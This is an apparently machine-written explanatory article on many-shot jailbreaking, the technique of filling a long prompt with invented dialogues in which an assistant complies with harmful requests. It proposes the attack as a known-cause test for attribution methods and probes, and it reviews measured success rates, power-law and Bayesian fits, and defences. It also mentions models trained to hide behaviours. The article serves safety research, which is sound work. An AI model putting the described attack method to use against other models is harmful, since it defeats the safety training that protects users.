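# Many-shot jailbreaks as a test of tools that trace harmful influence in long prompts

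## What a many-shot jailbreak is and why its cause is known

A many-shot jailbreak is a long prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Most of the prompt consists of invented dialogues, often hundreds of them, in which an assistant answers harmful requests. The prompt ends with one more harmful request, which the model tends to answer too. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) presented the technique as a security weakness that other developers should know about. The prompt can also be used to test tools that claim to find the causes of a model's behaviour, because whoever runs the experiment put the dialogues there and so knows what made the model fail.

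### How the attack works

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it produces a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's developer documentation page *context windows* likens it to a "working memory", separate from the far larger body of text used in training. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay. By April 2024 some held a million or more, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for each of its latest models. The attack depends on this growth. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the research paper behind Anthropic's account, Anil, Durmus and colleagues used prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, more than seventeen times what the older window could hold.

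A model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost anything, so developers train it further to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it example conversations with the replies they want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers can also train a model to follow instructions without giving it harmlessness training, and Anil and colleagues had access to a "helpful-only" model of this kind. Safety training lowers the probability of a harmful reply, usually to something very small but not to zero, and earlier text in the prompt can raise it again.

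In-context learning is one way in which earlier text does this. It is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, the numbers that training sets. If you give a model ten film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then an unlabeled eleventh, it will usually supply the missing word, although nobody has described the task. Anthropic regards the many-shot jailbreak as a special case of this ability, partly because success at both grows with the number of examples according to a power law. This resemblance is only suggestive, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same curve.

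In the jailbreak, the examples are dialogues that follow one pattern, in which the assistant answers whatever it is asked. Each dialogue consists of a request and the assistant's reply, and is called a demonstration or shot. The number of demonstrations is the shot count, written n, and the final request is the target query. Anil and colleagues generated the replies separately, without using the model under attack, then shuffled the demonstrations, formatted them as an ordinary conversation and sent it as a single prompt. On Claude 2.0, their main test model, the attack never worked with five demonstrations but worked consistently with 256, on tasks that ranged from insulting the user to producing violent or deceitful content.

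### Two kinds of diagnostic tool

The insult task is a harmless way to illustrate the tools. A prompt might contain a hundred short dialogues in which a user asks an innocent question, such as how long to boil an egg, and the assistant answers correctly but rudely. The user then asks about train times, and the model answers rudely again. Someone who has only the prompt and the reply wants to know why the model was rude.

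An attribution method gives each part of the prompt a score that estimates how much that part contributed to the reply. Here it would return a hundred scores, and the dialogue about the egg might have the highest. In *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey of such methods, Lee, Cho and colleagues describe several ways to compute the scores. Perturbation methods change part of the input and observe how the output changes. Other methods use the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, or compute how sensitive the output is to small changes at each token. The survey also lists weaknesses. For instance, perturbation can require a lot of computation and can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data.

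A probe is a simple readout that estimates some property from a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer produces for each token as the model processes the prompt. To build a rudeness probe, a researcher could average the activations from many rude replies and from many polite ones, then use the difference between the two averages as the direction of rudeness. Readings after ten, fifty and a hundred dialogues would then show whether the model's internal state drifts in that direction, but not whether the drift produces the rude reply. For this reason, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes linear probing as observational evidence, and classes as causal only methods that change something inside the model and measure the effect.

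### Why the tools need a planted cause

Suppose the attribution method does identify the egg as the cause. In an ordinary failure, nobody can check that answer, because nobody knows the true cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to find one. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The names of the function's two parameters, max and min, turned out to be misleading it. After they were renamed a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies. An automated investigator ran 5 to 15 experiments like this for each behaviour. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues do not treat the resulting explanations as ground truth, since many probably miss part of the cause.

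Plausibility is a poor substitute for such checking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a simple probe that learned to predict, with nontrivial accuracy, whether film-review sentences were positive or negative from the activations of a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for judging explanations. They attribute the unreliability of many of these metrics largely to the lack of any external reference.

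In a known-cause test, the researcher plants the cause of a behaviour, runs the tool, and compares the tool's answer with the planted cause. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets for this purpose and found deficiencies in three common attribution methods. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to disclose it. Because they knew each model's behaviour, they could measure how often an investigating agent named it correctly. The agent did so in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58 per cent when it also had a tool that generated varied text for the model to complete.

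Other researchers plant the cause in the prompt, usually as a single hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, then remove it and see whether the model's answer changes. A many-shot jailbreak extends this design from one removable cue to hundreds. The experimenter can vary how much of the cause is present by including anywhere from zero demonstrations to as many as fit in the context window. Each demonstration is a self-contained exchange, so the conversation is still well formed when one is removed. It is much harder to remove pixels from a photograph or words from a sentence and still have a well-formed input.

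Two metrics measure the outcome. The harmful-response rate is the share of target queries that the model answers instead of refusing, as judged by a classifier. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives one fixed harmful reply, so a lower value means the reply is more likely. The NLL can detect changes that the rate misses. If more demonstrations raise the probability of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a sample of a hundred answers will almost certainly contain no harmful ones in either case, but the NLL falls from 13.8 to 9.2.

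Anil and colleagues said they were looking for a "fruit-fly" of long-context vulnerabilities, meaning a simple case that is easy to study, and they had attacks and defences in mind. Using it to test diagnostic tools is a further step that calls for some caution. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read activations, all of kinds that had helped auditors find behaviours planted by fine-tuning. On naturally occurring behaviours, none of the three improved predictions of what a change to the prompt would do. Their explanation is that a planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept foreign to the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural failure is some ordinary feature of the prompt itself. The many-shot jailbreak falls between these cases, because its cause is in the prompt but is repeated hundreds of times, as few natural causes are. Failing on it is therefore stronger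 evidence against a tool than passing is in the tool's favour.

### What the experimenter actually knows

To say that the cause "is known" can mean three things, and the experimenter gets only one of them for free.

The broadest claim is that the prompt as a whole caused the failure. The model refuses the target query alone and answers it after the demonstrations, and only the text before the query has changed. The claim therefore holds by construction, provided that someone has checked that the model refuses the query alone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, checked this by discarding every candidate query that their models answered without demonstrations, which left 50. The attack must also still work on the model, or there will be very few failures for a tool to explain. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*,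 Dai and Patel (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, kept refusing most harmful queries at every shot count they tried.

To say that the harmful demonstrations caused the jailbreak is a stronger claim, because a prompt with 256 of them is also very long and shows an assistant complying 256 times in a row. Either feature might contribute, and Kim and colleagues report that harmless or even meaningless filler, combined with an instruction that gave the model a role, could also weaken refusal. Dai and Patel lay out competing hypotheses. The effect may depend only on the total number of compliant dialogues, whatever their content, or only on the number of harmful ones, or harmless dialogues may have their own effect, which could add to that of the harmful ones or work against it. Deciding between these hypotheses requires prompts that mix harmful and harmless dialogues in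 controlled proportions, because knowing that the experimenter planted harmful text does not show which one is right.

The narrowest claim names particular demonstrations, say numbers 12, 80 and 251. For this kind of claim, what someone planted differs most from what the model used. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate two notions of ground truth in the same way. One is the features that produced the correct label when the data was created, and the other is the features that influence the model's prediction. The two can differ even in a model that performs perfectly. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images designed so that objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training images while ignoring the objects at the centre. An attribution method that accurately reported this would have scored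 lower against the designers' answer key.

The obvious remedy is to measure each part's influence directly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of part j as

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j),

where f(x) is the model's output on the full input. For a many-shot prompt, part j is one demonstration and the output could be the probability of the harmful reply. Redundancy complicates this. Suppose that the model in the earlier example is rude 98 times in 100 with all hundred dialogues in place, and still 98 times in 100 after the loss of any one of them. Every dialogue then has an importance of zero, although together they account for nearly all of the rudeness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the word overdetermination for cases where several causes would each suffice to produce the result, and a prompt built from hundreds of similar examples invites something close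 to it. It may be that no short list of responsible demonstrations exists. Where one does exist, finding it takes experiments that remove or replace groups of demonstrations as well as single ones.

This gives two tests for any attribution method or probe. The first is whether its output grows with the shot count as the measured effect does. If the NLL falls steadily between 4 demonstrations and 256, then a probe reading that levels off at 16, or a set of attribution scores whose total stays flat, has missed something about the cause. The second is whether the tool finds the demonstrations that contribute most to the effect, so that removing the ones it ranks highest weakens the harmful reply more than removing the same number at random. A tool can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a program that only counted the dialogues in the prompt would produce a number that rises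 with every added demonstration, but it couldn't identify which ones mattered.

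## How harmful replies rise with the number of demonstrations

To check whether a tool's output grows in step with the effect, we need a measurement of the effect. Anil and colleagues made one in 2024, and a tool has to reproduce their curve. They used models from 2023 that newer ones have long since replaced, so the numbers are out of date, but the method and the shape of the curve are still useful.

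### What Anil and colleagues measured

Anil and colleagues mainly tested Claude 2.0. On one group of tasks, they also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Llama 2 (70B) from Meta, and Mistral 7B. They left out Google's models because those did not provide the probabilities needed to compute the NLL.

The researchers used three groups of tasks. The first contained requests that developers' usage policies forbid, in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. A helpful-only model wrote about 10,000 of these requests, and the researchers reviewed 200 from each category by hand. The second group contained yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, so the harmful reply is a single word. The third was the insult task, with 568 innocent questions that people had written for an earlier dataset.

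For the forbidden requests, the researchers needed a judge to tell refusals from harmful answers. They gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen labelled examples and had it classify each reply. On 2,000 replies that people had labelled by hand, it was right about 98 per cent of the time. These are the harmful-response rates for Claude 2.0, in per cent, with the number of demonstrations at the head of each column:

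| Category | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.17 | 5.86 | 18.36 | 36.72 | 51.17 | 72.66 |
| Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.95 | 8.20 | 33.20 | 64.45 | 67.58 |
| Illegal or regulated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 11.72 | 31.25 | 39.84 | 57.42 |
| Violent or hateful | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 3.91 | 13.67 | 28.91 | 39.06 |

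Every figure is a multiple of 1/256, so each is probably based on 256 target queries, and 0.39 per cent means a single harmful answer. The deception requests produced 1 harmful answer with 1 demonstration, 1 with 4, 3 with 8, 15 with 16, 94 with 64 and 186 with 205. A judge that errs about 2 per cent of the time could produce the first few by mistake. These rates alone show almost no effect up to 8 demonstrations and a steep climb after 16.

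The other tasks needed fewer demonstrations. Claude 2.0 was rude in more than half of its answers after about 8 dialogues and in more than 90 per cent after 256. All five models gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time after about 128 demonstrations.

Part of the team repeated the experiment with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. With 128 demonstrations and GPT-4 as the judge, 31 per cent of replies were harmful, towards the bottom of the range in the table. The rate therefore depends a good deal on the choice of queries and judge. The paper has no error bars, so small differences between its curves deserve little weight.

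### The power law behind the late rise

The NLL falls smoothly over the range in which the rates hardly move. Anil and colleagues found that it follows a power law on all three groups of tasks:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, C sets how high the curve starts, and α sets how fast it falls. K is the level that the NLL approaches as the prompt gets longer but never goes below. When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

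log NLL = log C − α log n,

which is a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α. A positive K makes the line flatten out as it nears that level.

An invented example shows how a smooth line and a late rise can describe the same behaviour. Suppose that the harmful reply is a single word, with C = 10, α = 0.3 and K = 0. Each time the number of demonstrations quadruples, the NLL falls by about a third:

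| Demonstrations | NLL | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 0.14% |
| 16 | 4.4 | 1.3% |
| 64 | 2.9 | 5.7% |
| 256 | 1.9 | 15% |

The first few demonstrations cause most of the drop in NLL, but the harmful reply is still very rare at that point. The effect of each added demonstration then shrinks quickly. In the example, going from 1 to 2 lowers the NLL by 1.9, while going from 100 to 101 lowers it by less than 0.01. A tool's total score doesn't match this pattern if it rises by the same amount with each added demonstration.

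The NLL also has a weakness when replies are long. The code adds up the NLL of every token in the reply, and for the forbidden requests the totals run to several hundred. At an NLL of 400, the probability of that exact text is e^(−400), so sampling would almost never produce it. The NLL therefore measures how likely one particular wording is. It can fall because the model has become more willing to comply, or because it has picked up the style of the demonstrations, which came from the same kind of source as the fixed reply. A tool that attributes the NLL to particular demonstrations may partly be finding the ones that teach style. The yes-or-no questions largely avoid this problem.

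To compare many-shot jailbreaking with ordinary in-context learning, Anil and colleagues tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six question-answering datasets, including TriviaQA, and measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answers. Researchers can therefore try the growth test on a task with no harmful content before applying it to jailbreaks.

The formula fails when there are no demonstrations. As n approaches zero, n^(−α) grows without limit, whereas a real model gives even a very unlikely reply some finite NLL. An appendix to the paper offers a bounded power law instead:

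NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The new quantity, n_c, is roughly the number of demonstrations at which the curve begins to bend. Well below n_c, the NLL stays close to C + K, its value with no demonstrations. Well above it, the curve falls like the ordinary power law. The bounded form fitted the psychopathy questions well even at small n, on a family of models older than Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues concede that the fit may be good only because this form has one more adjustable parameter. The bounded form is still more convenient for testing tools, because the demonstrations' total contribution is the difference between the NLL without them and the NLL with them, and the ordinary formula gives no usable value for the NLL without them.

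### Where the extra demonstrations go

To measure response rates, Anil and colleagues put their question-answer pairs in random order, took a block as long as the longest prompt, and made shorter prompts by cropping the block from the left. All prompts from one block therefore end with the same nearest demonstrations and target query, and longer prompts only add demonstrations farther from the query. For example, a prompt of 64 demonstrations contains the same 16 as the 16-demonstration prompt, preceded by 48 others. The code printed in the appendix differs from this description. It uses the loop counter to set where each prompt ends, so the first pass would produce an empty prompt and some later prompts would be too short. This looks like a mistake in the printed version, since the text clearly describes the intended method.

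They measured the NLL with a procedure that takes less compute. The model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it, so one pass over a block of 100 pairs measures 100 replies, the first with no demonstrations before it, the second with one, and so on. The code does this for blocks that start at successive places in the list, then averages over the blocks. The query changes at every step within a block, but most queries appear in many blocks, with the same pairs just before them and a varying number of more distant ones. The average therefore again compares short and long prompts for largely the same queries.

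In both procedures, the shot count seems to include the target's own pair, so "1 shot" may mean a query with no demonstration before it. This matters only at the lowest shot counts.

For any one query, then, the curve shows what more distant demonstrations add to the nearer ones already in place. It does not show what a demonstration right next to the query is worth. Once the results are averaged over many random orders, though, this distinction disappears. If you take a random sequence of 64 demonstrations and delete one, you are left with a random sequence of 63, whether you deleted the first, the last or one in the middle. The average cost of a deletion is therefore the same at every position,

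NLL(63) − NLL(64),

even in a model that relies far more on recent text.

If a tool removes one demonstration at a time, its scores averaged over random orders will match the steps of the curve, but they cannot show whether position matters. An experimenter could test this by replacing a demonstration with neutral text of the same length, so that the others stay where they are.

### What moves the intercept and what moves the slope

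The two parts of the curve have very different consequences for safety. With K at zero, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the NLL down to some level L is

n = (C/L)^(1/α).

In the invented example, doubling C multiplies this number by about ten. A higher intercept therefore makes the failure require a longer prompt, possibly longer than the context window can hold, but a long enough prompt still produces it. A defence has to bring α close to zero or raise K to prevent the failure at every prompt length. For this reason, Anil and colleagues examined which part of the curve each change affected.

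Changing the format of the dialogues, for instance by relabelling the two speakers, changed the intercept on the insult task but barely changed the slope. This may be partly because the model's internal representation of the unfamiliar labels became more like that of the usual ones as the conversation went on.

The evidence is mixed on whether model size affects the slope. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful reply. However, an appendix gives a formula in which size changes only the level, not the slope. The formula fits results for older models of up to 52 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It did not fit results on the psychopathy questions. Testers should therefore not assume that models of different sizes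 share a slope.

Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not flatten the slope. Harmful replies became less likely at the start of the curve, but each further demonstration still made them more likely. Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several stages of supervised fine-tuning on the insult task and of reinforcement learning on the insult and deception tasks. (One figure caption describes the intercept as falling, but the text and the plotted values show it rising.) Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities more or less extreme overall, which might have shifted the curve. The researchers tested this by rescaling the probabilities and found that it explained only a small part of the change.

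They then trained directly against the attack. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on prompts that contained up to ten demonstrations, in every combination of harmful and harmless, and always ended in a harmless reply. They tested it with up to 30 demonstrations. After about a billion tokens of training, the intercept had risen, but the slope was largely unchanged. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, gave the same result. Neither kind of training noticeably changed K.

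### What the demonstrations are about

The attack's success also depends on the topics of the demonstrations. Anil and colleagues kept the target queries in the deception category and varied the topic of the demonstrations. When all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category, the attack failed. When they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with demonstrations on deception. For target queries in most of the other categories, leaving out the target's topic weakened the attack, though it still grew stronger with more demonstrations.

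This comparison is useful for testing tools because both prompts contain the same number of harmful demonstrations, and neither contains any on the target topic. A probe that measures only how much harmful text is in the prompt would give similar readings for both, although only one changes the model's behaviour.

Anil and colleagues tested two defences that add text to the prompt, and these also differed in how well they worked. Placing 20 examples of refusals before the 205 demonstrations lowered the harmful-response rate only from 61 to 54 per cent. Placing a short warning before the demonstrations and another after the target query lowered it to 2 per cent. These figures are for deception requests according to the main text, but for a mixture of all the categories according to the appendix. The mixture fits better, since the rate for deception alone was 73 per cent with 205 demonstrations.

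A good attribution method should give the warnings a large negative score and the refusals a small one. This is a demanding test because the warnings take up only a few lines of a very long prompt, so a tool that assigns credit by length would fail it.

### A replication in which the slope flattened

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, repeated the measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 paper. They found the same power law up to 48 demonstrations, about as many as fitted reliably within their limit of 8,192 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies to 100 target queries in each dataset. On the insult task with no demonstrations, they rated 97 or 98 per cent of replies appropriate, both for the untuned model and for a version given extra training. The untuned model's score fell to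 58 per cent with 4 demonstrations and to 3 or 4 per cent with 48. Its scores fell less on three sets of harmful requests, where 54 to 79 per cent of replies were still appropriate at the longest prompts.

The extra training used about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts, with 8 to 65 demonstrations, that ended in a proper reply. Others were ordinary conversations, and a few were number puzzles to preserve in-context learning. After this training, the judges rated at least 96 per cent of replies to the longest prompts appropriate on each of the four datasets, including two that the training had not used.

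Training also flattened the slope of the line that Ackerman and Panickssery fitted to the logarithm of the average NLL per token. On the insult task, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, which is practically flat. On the two datasets that were new to the model, the slopes after training were 0.010 and 0.002, so further demonstrations no longer made the harmful reply more likely. On the set of harmful requests used in training, the line became flatter but still fell, with a slope of −0.011. They projected that the trained model would begin to fail on those requests at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, about four times the limit in their experiments.

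These results seem to contradict those of 2024, but Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to three times as many. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts about as long as the ones they tested, so their model may have learned to resist the pattern at any length, or only at the lengths it had seen. They acknowledge that the slope might change in longer prompts, and suggest that training on longer examples could then help.

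They also tested a defence in which the company hosting the model removes the standard speaker labels from a user's text, so an attacker has to invent others. Without extra training, this flattened the slope on the three sets of harmful requests but left it at −0.013 on the insult task. Anil and colleagues had tested format changes only on the insult task, so their finding that format doesn't affect the slope may not hold for other tasks.

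The trained model could still learn from examples in general. It did as well as before on a task of working out from examples alone how to label strings of ones and zeros. But as a side effect of the training, judges preferred the untuned model's replies to the trained model's in long, ordinary conversations.

### Pairs of models as a second known-cause test

In the tests so far, the experimenter changes the prompt and keeps the model fixed. With a pair of models like Ackerman and Panickssery's, the experimenter can instead give both models the same prompt, so any difference in their responses must come from training. The experimenter has measured that difference and can check a tool's explanation against it. A program that only counts dialogues fails this test because it gives the same number for both models.

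The scores a tool should report depend on which part of the curve training changed. In the invented example, going from 1 demonstration to 256 lowers the NLL by 8.1. If training reduced α to zero, the NLL would stay at 10 for any number of demonstrations, and their scores should sum to zero. If training instead raised C from 10 to 12 without changing α, the probability of the harmful reply at 256 demonstrations would fall from 15 to 10 per cent. The total drop in NLL would still increase to 9.7, because the curve would start higher and fall by the same proportion. A correct tool would therefore give the demonstrations larger scores in the safer model. A test that expected smaller scores in a safer model would rate a correct tool as wrong, so the comparison has to use the whole curve.

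The same test works for probes, but its results need more caution. If a probe's reading rises equally in both models while the harmful reply becomes more likely in only one, the probe is probably detecting the prompt's content rather than its effect on the reply. However, fine-tuning also changes the activations, so a direction found in the first model may not represent the same thing in the second.

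Researchers outside Anthropic cannot easily use the 2024 models for this, because the experiments relied on proprietary models, code and data. Llama 3.1 8B is openly available, and its extra training was modest enough for others to repeat. But the published measurements stop at 48 demonstrations, and the original attack was most effective with hundreds, so a tester would first have to extend the measurements to that range.

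### Models from 2025 and 2026

Before Anil and colleagues announced their findings in April 2024, Anthropic had briefed other developers and added mitigations to its own systems. Later models also differ in ways that affect the curve. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested many-shot attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer. Most of these tests used arithmetic problems. The attacker controlled a passage that the model was told to ignore, and tried to make the model give a wrong answer, such as 42 for every problem.

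The attack generally succeeded less often as the models spent more computation on reasoning, although in some settings a little more reasoning at first made it succeed more often. Zaremba and colleagues chose tasks with unambiguous right answers, so their results are weaker evidence about harmful requests. They do show that the attack's success rate on a reasoning model depends on the amount of reasoning as well as the number of demonstrations. A tester who varies the number of demonstrations therefore has to hold the amount of reasoning constant.

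Results from 2026 vary between models. GPT-OSS-20B mostly kept refusing in the experiments by Dai and Patel, whereas *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that success rose with the number of harmful demonstrations on every model it tested. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found the attack effective on both open models and models available only through an API, but adding a single safety demonstration at the end of the prompt substantially reduced its success. The 20 refusals that had little effect on Claude 2.0 were at the beginning of the prompt. Their position may partly explain why they helped less, though the models and the wording also differed.

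## What two models of in-context learning predict for a single demonstration

To check an attribution method's scores, a tester needs to know how much one demonstration should contribute, but the measured curve shows only the combined effect of n demonstrations. Two published models of in-context learning imply different answers. One treats the language model as averaging its demonstrations, and the other treats each demonstration as evidence that shifts the odds between competing behaviours.

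### Averaging the demonstrations

An appendix to the paper by Anil and colleagues describes a simplified language model with three stages. The early layers summarise each demonstration at its last token. In a middle layer, a single attention head (a component that carries a weighted average of information from earlier tokens to a later one) averages all n summaries with equal weight and passes the result to the target query. The remaining layers compute the reply from only the query and this average. The design simplifies earlier findings that one vector can encode a task, which came from prompts of about ten examples.

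Call the summary of demonstration i v_i, a vector, and the average of all n summaries h_n. If the experimenter draws demonstrations at random, h_n approaches v, the average over every possible demonstration. The probability of the harmful reply is a smooth function f of the query x and the average. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature there, gives

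f(x + h_n) ≈ f(x + v) + D·(h_n − v) + ½ (h_n − v)ᵀ H (h_n − v),

where D holds the first derivatives of f and H the second derivatives. The first term is the limit for a very long prompt. The second term is zero on average over random draws, because h_n misses v equally in all directions. The third term involves squared misses, which don't cancel. The variance of an average of n draws is 1/n times that of a single draw, so

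average probability ≈ f(x + v) + c/n,

where the constant c depends on H and on how much the summaries vary. (The printed derivation leaves out the factor of one half, but this changes only c.) The probability therefore approaches its limit as a power law with exponent −1. The NLL does the same, as long as the limiting probability isn't zero.

A second derivation gives the same exponent. Attention weights are never exactly zero, so the head also gives some weight to the token that marks the start of the prompt. If that token has r times the weight of one demonstration, its share of the total is r/(n + r), which shrinks as r/n for large n.

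For a single demonstration, the averaging model has an odd consequence. Adding one moves the average by

(v_new − h_n)/(n + 1),

so its effect depends on how it differs from the demonstrations already there. Some additions raise the probability of the harmful reply and others lower it, each by an amount of order 1/n. The average gain is only the difference between c/n and c/(n + 1), which is of order 1/n². With a hundred demonstrations, the individual effects could be around a hundred times larger than their mean. In a model that worked this way, a correct tool would return a mixture of positive and negative scores that nearly cancelled, and a tester who expected every harmful demonstration to have a positive score would wrongly fail it.

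Real models probably don't work this way, at least on long replies. With K at zero, an exponent of −1 would halve the NLL each time the number of demonstrations doubled. Anil and colleagues don't report exponents, but their plots give a rough idea of the slopes. On the forbidden requests, Claude 2.0's NLL stayed between roughly 400 and 560 from 1 demonstration to 64, so the slope was no steeper than about −0.08. The slope of −0.013 that Ackerman and Panickssery found on the insult task is also far too shallow, whichever base of logarithm they used. On the yes-or-no personality questions, by contrast, the plotted NLL runs from about 10 down to 0.001, so some of those slopes may be −1 or steeper.

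A positive K could explain a shallower fall in NLL, but not a steady one. If NLL = C/n + K, the second demonstration brings half of the fall that remains after the first, and 94 per cent of it has come by the sixteenth. The measured lines for the forbidden requests kept falling fairly steadily up to 64 demonstrations. Anil and colleagues offered the model as a possible mechanism and left testing it to future work.

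In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) reject the averaging model for another reason. They argue that real curves level off with both very few and very many demonstrations, whereas the model predicts levelling only with very many. This objection seems too strong. The 1/n result is an approximation for large n, and the start-token variant has a finite value at n = 0, when all the attention goes to the start token. The start token's share of attention, r/(n + r), equals (1 + n/r)^(−1), which is the bounded power law with an exponent of −1 and a bend at n = r. The size of the exponent is better evidence against the averaging model than the shape of the curve.

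### Demonstrations as evidence

Arora and colleagues assume that a language model can perform many tasks and assigns each a probability of being the one the prompt calls for. Each task has a prior probability, and each demonstration updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem in favour of the tasks under which that demonstration was more likely. The prediction for the next reply is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities.

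With two tasks, here complying and refusing, their law is

p(n) = [ρ₊ P₊^(κn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(κn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(κn) + ρ₋ P₋^(κn)].

Here p(n) is the probability of the harmful reply after n demonstrations, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors of complying and refusing. P₊ is the probability of a harmful reply under the complying task, and P₋ is its probability under the refusing task. The efficiency coefficient κ lets one demonstration count for more or less than one full Bayesian update, since demonstrations vary in length and how informative they are. Arora and colleagues call this coefficient K, but K already stands for the floor of the power law.

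The law is easier to read in two steps. If w is the current probability of the complying task, then

p(n) = w P₊ + (1 − w) P₋, and

log(w/(1 − w)) = log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + n κ log(P₊/P₋).

Every demonstration therefore adds the same amount, κ log(P₊/P₋), to the log-odds of complying. Suppose the prior probability of complying is 0.001, P₊ is 0.98, P₋ is 0.01 and κ is 0.05. Each demonstration then adds 0.23, and about 30 of them make complying as likely as refusing. If safety training cut the prior to 0.0001, it would take about 40.

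Raising the intercept of the power law multiplies the number of demonstrations needed for a jailbreak, whereas lowering the prior in the Bayesian law adds a fixed number. Comparing two models that differ only in their safety training could show which law is closer to the truth.

The steps are constant because Arora and colleagues derive the law by treating all the demonstrations in a prompt as identical. The law therefore predicts how much an average demonstration contributes, but not which ones contribute most.

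### How well the Bayesian law fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the law in a setting where they knew the true priors. They trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five random processes, each used equally often, then measured how well the models learned a process from examples in the prompt. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, matching the training mix. The fitted efficiency also tended to rise with the length of each example.

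They compared the Bayesian law with the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic law, which is an S-shaped curve when n is on a logarithmic scale. They measured error as the typical gap between the fitted and measured probabilities, divided by the average measured probability. When they fitted each law to the first 5 per cent of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an error of 0.0493, compared with 0.0621 for the power law, 0.0814 for the logistic law and 0.1138 for the bounded power law.

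This advantage does not always hold. With the first 10 per cent of the curve, the power law had a slightly lower error on average (0.042 against 0.044), and it stayed slightly ahead with 20 and 50 per cent. The advantage also depends on a simplification that reduces the number of fitted quantities. Without that simplification, the Bayesian law had the worst error of all, 0.1820.

They then fitted the laws to seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The six datasets included three sets of yes-or-no personality questions and a new many-shot jailbreaking set built from HarmBench requests. On the jailbreaking set, they measured the probability of a short opening phrase that signals compliance, which avoids the enormous NLLs of full-length replies. These are the average errors:

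| Law | Average error | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.1599 | Chosen for its shape |
| Bayesian | 0.1628 | Derived from Bayes' theorem |
| Bounded power law | 0.1637 | Chosen for its shape |
| Power law | 0.1675 | Observed curves and the averaging model |

Most of the differences are not statistically significant. The logistic law does have a significantly lower average error than the Bayesian law, although the logistic law is not based on a theory of demonstrations. The Bayesian law has a lower average error than the two power laws only because of one of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, Gemma 7B on the jailbreaking set, where its error was 0.42 and theirs were 0.58 and 0.63. Without that combination, both power laws would have a slightly lower average error than the Bayesian law.

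No law fitted the jailbreaking set well. The Bayesian law's error ranged from 0.19 to 1.21, where 1 means that predictions are typically off by as much as the average probability. The Bayesian law had the lowest error on three of the seven models, and the bounded power law had the lowest or tied for the lowest on the other four.

### What safety training changes

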